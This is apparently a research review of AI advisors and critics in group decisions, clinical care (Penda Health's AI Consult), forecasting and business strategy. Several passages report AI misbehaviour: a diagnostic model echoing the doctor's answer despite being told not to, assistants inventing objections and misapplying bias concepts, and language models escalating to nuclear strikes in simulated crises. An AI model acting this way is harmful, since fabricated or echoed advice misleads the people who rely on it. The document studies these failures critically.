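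The researchers recruited 350 people online, who worked in 120 groups, usually of three. Each group read profiles of eight real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences out of RiskComp's training data. It was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on such defendants. The practice cases included no such defendants, so the groups couldn't notice the weakness in advance.

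Some groups had no critic. The others had one of four critics, which differed in what they challenged and whether they joined the discussion.

| The critic challenged | Three short questions at the start | Replies throughout the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | No significant effect on accuracy | More accurate decisions |
| The majority view in the group | No significant effect | No significant effect |

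The interactive critics checked each message and replied with a challenge if it both analysed the case and agreed with the view they had to oppose.

The one success is fairly weak evidence. If the critic had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. With four designs, the chance that at least one would look this good even if none had any effect is roughly one in six. The improvement also came mainly on the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. There was no reliable gain on the kind missing from its training data, where a critic could have helped most. One critic asked its group whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. That was the right question, but the critic had no information about RiskComp's training and so couldn't help the group answer it.

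The critics of RiskComp had to oppose its prediction even when it was right, as it was in slightly more than half of these cases. If the interactive critic helped, it was probably by making people examine the case rather than by being right. Groups with this critic had much longer discussions than groups with no critic. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critics of the majority may have argued poorly or lowered people's confidence. People may also find it easier to hear that a program is wrong than that they are.

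Members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest average rating, 4.1 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a critic did (3.8 against 4.4). In the older strategy experiments, too, consensus groups were happier but produced worse plans. An organisation that chose among these critics by staff ratings of their meetings might therefore have rejected the one whose groups were most accurate.

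### When a junior disagrees

Nobody in those groups had power over anyone else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a hierarchy. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made business decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bolder one. The seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

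Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

Juniors' ratings of how safe they felt to disagree fell from 4.3 out of 7 without AI to 3.2 with the private channel, although the researchers had expected the channel to make them feel safer. Their satisfaction with the process also fell, from 3.8 to 2.9. With AI counterarguments alone, juniors felt about as safe as they did without AI, and their satisfaction rose to 4.9. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

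Interviews suggest why the private channel failed. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and couldn't defend them without revealing that they had made them. In Nemeth's experiments, an argument lost much of its effect when readers knew someone had assigned it. Here, a sincere objection may have lost force because it seemed to come from a machine. If an AI advisor had presented Margaret Henoch's doubts about Curveball as its own, officials might have found them easier to dismiss than an email from a CIA officer.

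Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The AI's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the process, although the groups still usually decided against them. Because the tasks had no correct answer, the results do not show how often the seniors should have given way.

### Getting people to think again

People working alone may be attached to their first idea, even with no majority to resist. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, others read a guide to thinking about conflicts between the site's users, and the rest received two rounds of four objections from an AI that spoke for unhappy residents and city staff.

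After facing the AI, students edited an average of 1.9 of their ideas, compared with 0.5 among those who worked unaided. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. The AI objected that some older people don't use smartphones or computers, and the student changed the chatbot to pass people on to the city's call centre.

However, students with the written guide edited an average of 1.6 ideas, not significantly fewer than students with the AI. Much of the benefit seems to come from directing people's attention to the conflicts, which a written guide can also do. The AI raised some concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. The guide seemed to inhibit students, who added fewer new ideas than those working unaided. No independent judge assessed whether the final designs were better.

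Students could also mark ideas that they didn't want the AI to criticise further, and 11 of the 15 did. Some marked their plan to use a chatbot or AI. Marking ideas saves time on settled questions, but it also lets people exempt the assumption they most need to examine.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested whether AI advice reduces familiar reasoning errors. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, some of whom could consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one question, participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Without AI, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among people told they had already paid a large non-refundable fee than among those told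 they had paid a small one. Among people shown AI advice by default, the gap was 16 points.

In another question, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes but got stuck behind a truck. This bad luck raised the share of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 percentage points among those without AI advice, compared with 10 points among those shown it.

In the hotel question, though, the assistant recommended the free room as the better option. BIT also tested a version that was supposed to withhold answers and encourage reflection, which is closer to supplying considerations. That version did not significantly reduce the effect of the hotel fee and was less effective than direct advice on the taxi question. These results are discouraging for advisors that avoid recommendations, at least on questions where one answer is clearly better.

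Many more people gave up in the AI groups, which seriously weakens the comparison. Of those without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those shown advice and 65% of those given the reflective version. The people who stayed in the AI groups may have been more patient or more willing to listen to an AI. When BIT later removed the assistant and asked two similar questions, people who had used it did not do significantly better than those who hadn't.

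### Comparing two diagnoses

Doctors have more expertise with which to judge an AI's advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. The team, which included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis and compare it with the doctor's. The AI then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each possibility. This list offered considerations, but the AI's diagnosis was also a recommendation.

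Doctors using only ordinary resources, such as medical reference sites, scored 75%. The same doctors scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Another group, who saw the AI's opinion first, scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% is small enough to be chance. Some of the first group's improvement may have come from having a second look, since no group revised its answers without AI. The AI alone scored 87%, so there was no sign that combining it with a doctor beat using it alone.

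An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit for doctors. The structured comparison may explain the newer trial's better result, though its doctors also had more experience with AI.

There was also some harm that the average doesn't show. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion. Nearly all the drops were of one point out of four.

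Showing the AI the doctor's answer first made it less independent, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A doctor who receives such an opinion may take it as independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own answer.

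Showing the AI's opinion first keeps the AI from echoing the doctor, but it may influence the doctor's thinking in the same way. Software could avoid both problems by having the AI assess the case without seeing the doctor's answer, then hiding the AI's assessment until the doctor has committed to an answer.

### How AI Consult works

The most extensive evidence about an AI advisor comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete a three-year course and treat everything from coughs to heart disease. Penda's advisor, AI Consult, reads the medical record as the clinical officer writes it.

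When the officer finishes a section, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything. The reason is a consideration and the suggested action is closer to a recommendation, so studies of AI Consult test both together.

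The first version of Penda's tool, in 2024, commented only when an officer asked, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. It tried running them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the standard for those alerts more lenient.

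Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

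These are large effects for such a cheap tool, but the reviewers saw only the written record. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

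### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial was cluster-randomised, with 103 clinical officers randomly assigned to two groups and each patient counted in their clinician's group. In one group, 52 officers had AI Consult, and in the other, 51 did not. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

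Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A treatment failure meant the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But the main statistical result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, favoured AI Consult. A ratio below 1 means the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were lower with AI Consult. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a slight harm. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

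The crude and adjusted figures can disagree because the mix of the two patient groups differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group with more patients there will have more failures, regardless of the AI's effect. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result.

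| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI reduces failures at both clinics, but its total looks worse because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients is a likely explanation.

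The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is still a better guide than the crude one, but it doesn't establish a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

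The panel also reviewed 2,000 patient records. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The improvement in written plans therefore did not fully carry over to patients' recovery.

### Where the benefit was lost

The first of the five conditions is that something important is missing and the advisor can find it. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, and about 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so there was plenty to find. But the software could read only what the clinician had typed. Korom and colleagues describe three patient safety incidents in which the notes lacked detail the AI would have needed.

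AI Consult was also poor at judging whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. Reviewers found testing errors in 29% of visits where its final rating for testing was red and 31% where it was green. In the randomised trial, about 5% of patients whom clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes got a test, with or without AI Consult.

The second condition is that false warnings don't bury the useful points. The panel in the randomised trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is a good safety record, but safe and appropriate advice can still matter little to the patient.

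The 2025 study gives a rougher but more demanding test. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of cases where the final alert about the diagnosis was red, compared with 20.5% where it was green. The colours were informative, but more than half of these red alerts came with no diagnostic error that the reviewers could see, and a fifth of the green ones missed an error. Clinicians may have had good reasons to leave some of those red alerts standing. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

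AI Consult did worst on the third condition, that people accept good points and reject bad ones. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts, partly followed 57.3%, and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of their responses clinically unjustified. Clinicians had ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from people who had followed some or all of the advice.

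Most of these clinicians had evidently read the alert and accepted part of it. For example, an officer might add a test the AI suggested but keep an antibiotic it flagged as questionable. This may be as much a failure of the fourth condition, that accepted points get the right weight, as of the third.

The 2025 study shows that an organisation can change how people respond to an AI's alerts. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts ended nearly as many visits with a red alert as those who couldn't. Penda sped up the software, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with a red alert then fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

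The randomised trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain its weaker results. But clinicians under pressure to clear red alerts may also act on incorrect ones, a risk that trials with deliberately planted errors can measure. Clinicians can also clear alerts by rewriting their notes without changing the patient's care.

AI Consult produced red alerts for two patients who died, but the alerts may not have reached their clinicians. One was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died during the first month of the 2025 study. Several red alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the baby's breathing again, but alerts weren't appearing reliably at the time, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician didn't have AI Consult. The silent version recorded red alerts about the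 heart and lungs.

Even a clinician who understands an alert may have reasons to resist it. In the randomised trial, 76% of feverish patients in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the habit of prescribing them is deeply ingrained. Patients may reinforce it, because a clinician who rightly refuses a prescription may lose them to someone who will write it. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

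The fifth condition is that the changed decision leads to a better result. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, and only about 2% had a treatment failure. If treatment errors caused half of all failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall by 6.5%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 19. Running the model cost four cents a patient, so even a benefit that small could be worthwhile, but a trial of this size could not detect it.

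Clinicians in the comparison group may also have benefited from earlier use of AI Consult. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients at the same network four days later, so some of them had probably just spent weeks using the tool. During that rollout, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes. If clinicians in the comparison group kept those habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's value. BIT found no such learning, but its participants had used an assistant for only a few minutes.

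### Invented objections

A critic that must always object will sometimes have to make up an objection. BIT's trial produced the clearest example by accident. One question offered a cheap online magazine subscription or a more expensive package that included the print edition. For half the participants, BIT added a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the package. Marketers use such decoys to make the package look like a bargain.

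People without AI showed no decoy effect in this trial, but people shown AI advice did. BIT isn't certain why, but its tests of the assistant suggest an explanation. When there was no decoy, there was in effect no bias to find, but the assistant could still describe the ordinary choice between two subscriptions as "price anchoring", a trick in which a high price distorts people's judgment, and so push them towards the cheaper one. BIT considers this a misuse of the concept. When there was a decoy, the assistant could identify it correctly and then recommend the expensive package anyway.

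The other experiments produced different kinds of false warning. In the trial with American doctors, the AI told one participant that a patient had a fever, though the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The doctor pointed this out, and the AI immediately agreed. An error like this does little harm if the user can check it against the written case and does.

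In the reoffending experiment, some critics kept asking about facts that the profiles didn't include. The groups did lack this information, but they had no way to get it. Some participants made fun of these critics. When another critic repeated itself, a participant suggested letting "the devil dance by its own".

The design students could label the AI's objections while reading them. They applied labels 125 times. About half of these were "useful", 26% were "not useful" and 7% were "unclear". The rest were labels the students wrote themselves, such as "fixable". These figures measure the students' opinions of the objections, not whether the objections were true. The AI could suggest that older residents would struggle with a chatbot, but it couldn't give the number of older residents.

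AI Consult has a partial safeguard against needless objections, because it can return green when it finds no concerns. Penda gave the model examples of records that deserved each colour and relaxed the standards that had produced too many alerts. The critics in the reoffending experiment had to oppose a side in every case and could not report that they found nothing wrong. A designer can easily let a critic report no problems, then test whether it does so by including some sound plans among those it reviews.

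Successfully answering invented objections can also give people false confidence. Some of the design students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the AI. Han and Martelaro warn that testing ideas against the AI is no substitute for asking the people who would use the website.

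## AI advice on forecasts and business strategy

AI advice is harder to evaluate in business strategy than in Penda's clinics. The clinics see thousands of patients with similar complaints, and researchers could phone them two weeks later to ask whether they had recovered. A chief executive may make only one large acquisition in a career. Its results can take five years to become clear, and by then the economy has changed, and shareholders and staff may still disagree about whether it succeeded. Rivals also respond to a company's plans, for example by cutting their prices.

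Few of an advisor's warnings are ever clearly tested, so executives have little chance to learn which ones are false. Researchers have mostly studied forecasts instead. A forecast of next month's share price can be checked a month later, and a company that is badly wrong about what will happen will usually make bad decisions too.

### Executives and Nvidia

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Everyone saw a chart of the price, which had risen steeply, and privately wrote down a forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to each other. Everyone then made a second forecast.

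In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion groups' revisions had improved their accuracy. The ChatGPT group also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because someone who copies a figure from a chatbot will copy its decimals too.

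The finding about optimism is stronger than the finding about accuracy, because everyone was forecasting the same price and accuracy therefore depended on what one volatile stock did in one month. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $130, the ChatGPT group would have moved to $135.11 and the discussion groups to $127.80. The ChatGPT group would then have been closer if the price had ended above about $131.50.

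Research on other stocks suggests that the optimism is a real fault. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by Clifton Green, a finance professor whose team asked language models to rank stocks by expected return. The models relied heavily on past returns, although they could show knowledge of this bias in people. Changing the instructions reduced this reliance only modestly. A chatbot like this, with no live market data, would probably predict further large gains for a stock that had soared.

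The executives in the Nvidia experiment could ask ChatGPT whatever they liked, including just what the price would be, and nobody told it to look for what they had missed. An advisor that supplied considerations might have listed what could make Nvidia's shares fall, or asked how often a stock that had risen so fast went on rising. The colleagues seem to have done some of this, and the researchers suggest that they brought different views and didn't want to look gullible. But no group used both ChatGPT and discussion, and no group reconsidered without either, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from colleagues helping and how much from ChatGPT giving bad advice. Green's results also give some reason to doubt that asking for objections would remove the bias entirely.

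### A biased assistant that helped

An earlier experiment had nearly the opposite result. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people recruited online to answer six questions about the end of 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. Everyone had to consult an AI assistant at least once.

One group used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that was instructed to act like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It was supposed to start from the base rate (how often similar things have happened), set out the best evidence on each side and then give a numerical forecast. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, much weaker model that was instructed not to give forecasts.

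The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth, and put the six questions on a common scale.

| Assistant | Average error on all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The biased assistant helped about as much as the good one, even though its own forecasts were much less accurate. When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by about 470% and the good one by 20%.

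A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power of its network, explains much of this result. Many participants apparently confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast among people with the biased assistant was five orders of magnitude higher, and far closer to the truth. That assistant's own answer was 57% too high, but still a large improvement for anyone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The good assistant's answer was also in the right range, and Schoenegger and colleagues aren't sure why more of its users didn't follow it. Without this question, the good assistant did better than the biased one, and both still beat the weak model. The researchers decided to leave the question out after seeing the results, so this comparison is less reliable.

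The experiment suggests that people who know little about a subject can gain a lot from a rough number, even one that comes with bad reasoning. It doesn't show how much the considerations helped. The control group received no forecasts, but it also had a worse model, so either difference could explain its larger errors. Everyone had an assistant, so people might have done better with none, although the researchers think this is unlikely.

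Leaving out the Bitcoin question again, users of the biased assistant were individually more accurate on average than people in the control group, but their median forecast was less accurate. Its error was 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 among users of the good assistant. When people make their own mistakes, some guess too high and others too low, so the median removes much of the error. People who get their numbers from the same assistant tend to be wrong in the same direction. Including the Bitcoin question reverses this result too, so it is tentative, but an agency that gave all its analysts the same advisor would have good reason to check for this problem.

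### Stronger and weaker businesses in Kenya

Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that skilled forecasters gained more or less than unskilled ones. But the user mattered a great deal in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners an assistant based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 received business guides, which people rarely read.

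The owners asked about problems ranging from crop pests to bankruptcy. One coffee seller asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay. The assistant usually answered with three to five practical suggestions, and each owner received nearly 24 suggestions on average over the experiment.

The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. As planned in advance, the researchers also compared businesses that had performed above and below the median before the experiment. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. After the researchers corrected for having run several tests, the harm was still statistically significant but the benefit fell just short, so the harm is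 more certain.

Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked the assistant similar questions and got similar suggestions, but they used the suggestions differently. The researchers trained a program to guess from the messages whether an owner's business was stronger or weaker, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Among weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised this by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses more often described specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

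Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at choosing among suggestions of mixed quality. The weaker owners failed to meet the third of the five conditions, which is to accept good points and reject bad ones. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* concludes from the study that companies need to train people to tell good advice from bad.

That may be right, but the evidence about choices comes from an exploratory analysis of owners' written survey answers. Money could explain some of the difference. A café owner with savings can buy gaming accessories to rent out, while one without savings can still cut prices. The same discount might also be profitable in a busy shop but do serious harm to a quiet one. If so, teaching weaker owners to judge advice would help them less than it seems.

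*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the user's abilities matter. It studied 78 people in teams of three, and 14 of the teams had access to one of four language models. The users' abilities predicted their accuracy, but the models' test scores did not. With only three or four teams per model, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference between models. Some participants copied the model's answer, some used it to check a guess and others reasoned back and forth with it. Because they chose these approaches themselves, it's hard to say whether a better approach would have helped the weaker users.

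The Kenyan owners mostly received recommendations, each with an explanation of its benefits. An AI that pointed out considerations could instead have shown them how much more they would need to sell to make up for a discount. If a kiosk charges 100 shillings for an item that costs it 80, a 10% discount cuts the profit per item from 20 shillings to 10, so the owner has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. The AI doesn't know whether the street has that many more customers, but the owner probably does. Nobody has tested whether such advice would have prevented the weaker businesses' losses, but it would at least have given the owners something to check before they cut their prices.

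### Opponents who react

The kiosk's competitors might match its discount, and in war, predicting the other side's response is most of the problem. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes US national security agencies exploring AI systems that speed up planning, advise commanders under pressure and generate options for what a force could do. An option that the planners hadn't thought of is a consideration, but it becomes a recommendation once the system ranks it first.

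Research on language models in wargames has often put the model in charge instead of having it advise a person. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models took part in simulated crises. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes including nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training on human feedback. These models are now old, and a model that makes bad decisions might still raise objections that are useful to a general.

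The results matter more when a model is used to simulate an opponent. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes simulations in which models play the leaders of opposing countries. Planners could use such a simulation as a cheap red team, and a board could have a model play a competitor in the same way. If the simulated enemy responds to a blockade by cutting an undersea cable the planners had overlooked, they have learned something even if the real enemy would be unlikely to do it. But a model that escalates too readily would make the plan look more dangerous than it is, and planners who believed it might abandon a sound plan or decide to strike first. Running several models would show how much the response depends on the choice of model, although they could all escalate too readily.

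*Managing Escalation* also lists the ability to act without emotion as a supposed strength of AI that may be a weakness in a crisis. The Nvidia researchers similarly complained that ChatGPT lacked the "fear of heights" people feel when they look at a soaring share price.

### How well AI forecasts alone

The models in the Nvidia, Kenyan and 2023 forecasting experiments were much weaker forecasters than today's systems. In an early tournament, GPT-4 could not clearly beat a strategy that used no information. The forecasting site Metaculus has since compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Wilson (2026) gives the AI team's scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

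| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual AI system.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *AIA Forecaster* had reported parity in 2025, but on questions that had already been settled, where a search can accidentally turn up the answer.

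Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, disputes the July claim. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make superforecasters more accurate. It adds that one older model's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. This part of the benchmark therefore measures little of either side's skill beyond reading a price.

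These are fair objections to ForecastBench, but the Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts, because the professionals answer the same questions in the same season. An advisor also doesn't have to beat professionals to forecast better than the person it advises. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many AI systems had overtaken the typical member of the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. Executives know more than the public about their own industries, but few of them practise forecasting or track their accuracy.

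There is less evidence on the questions strategists care about most. Forecasting tournaments tend to use questions that can be settled within months from public records. Nobody has a long record of AI forecasts about what a market will look like in ten years, or how a rival will respond if a company enters it. Human forecasters have not shown that they can answer many such questions accurately either.

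### What reasons add to a forecast

If the AI forecasts better than the company does, the company might ask it only for a numerical forecast and not for overlooked considerations. Few experiments show whether it should, because most provided both the forecast and the considerations, or neither.

| What the AI supplied | Where |
|---|---|
| Considerations without a forecast | Only the control group of Schoenegger and colleagues, which had a weak model |
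| A forecast alone | ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, which score only the numbers |
| Both | The other two assistants of Schoenegger and colleagues, and probably the chatbots that the executives and the 14 forecasting teams used |
| Recommendations or decisions | The assistant of Otis and colleagues and the models in simulated crises |

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. His question was how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. A second company's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

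FutureSearch's system also gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable is tight, and people may not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The fourth was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so a 50% fall would be hard to demonstrate. Someone deciding whether to fund the project should treat this reason differently, because it makes a fall harder to prove but no less likely to happen. A funder who saw only "7%" wouldn't know that the figure partly reflects a lack of statistics.

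The forecast also leaves open whether a 7% chance is good enough. A cautious investor might walk away, while a philanthropist might think a 7% chance of sparing millions of people half their colds is worth funding. Even a company that cares only about money may want something other than the most accurate forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales, probably because a shop that bakes only what it expects to sell sometimes runs out. The owner has to decide how much waste to accept to avoid disappointing customers.

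de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a broader version of this argument. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, he thinks that the probability of a single outcome is often of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. For a company facing rivals, the last part matters most, because its own choice is one of the things that could change the forecast.

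Reasons also help people combine a forecast with what only they know. Suppose an AI reads the public accounts of a company's supplier and puts the chance that it will go bankrupt this year at 30%. A director knows that the supplier has quietly asked for early payment. If 60% of suppliers that are about to fail do this, and 10% of the others do, the chance of bankruptcy rises to 72%:

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

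That is correct only if the AI didn't already know about the request. If the AI had read about the request in a trade paper, the 30% would already reflect it, and the director would be counting it twice. The director can check this if the AI lists its main reasons.

The director could tell the AI about the request and let it revise its own forecast, which would often work better. This only works if the director is allowed to share the information and realises that it matters. A list of reasons can help the director realise this, since reading that the supplier "shows no sign of a cash shortage" may remind them of the odd phone call from last week.

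Older research suggests that human input improved AI forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which language models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, and in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of either kind alone. The models were weaker then, so the gain may be smaller now. It could also disappear if the people got their forecasts from an AI.

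A decision-maker who overrules a better forecaster on a hunch will usually make the forecast worse. In the trial with American doctors, the AI alone scored at least as well as doctors who had seen its opinion. A sensible rule would be to change the AI's forecast only when its stated reasons omit a specific fact or get one wrong. This gives the decision-maker a much narrower role than reconsidering the whole question, and the rule is hard to follow because almost anyone can find a fact that seems to be missing.

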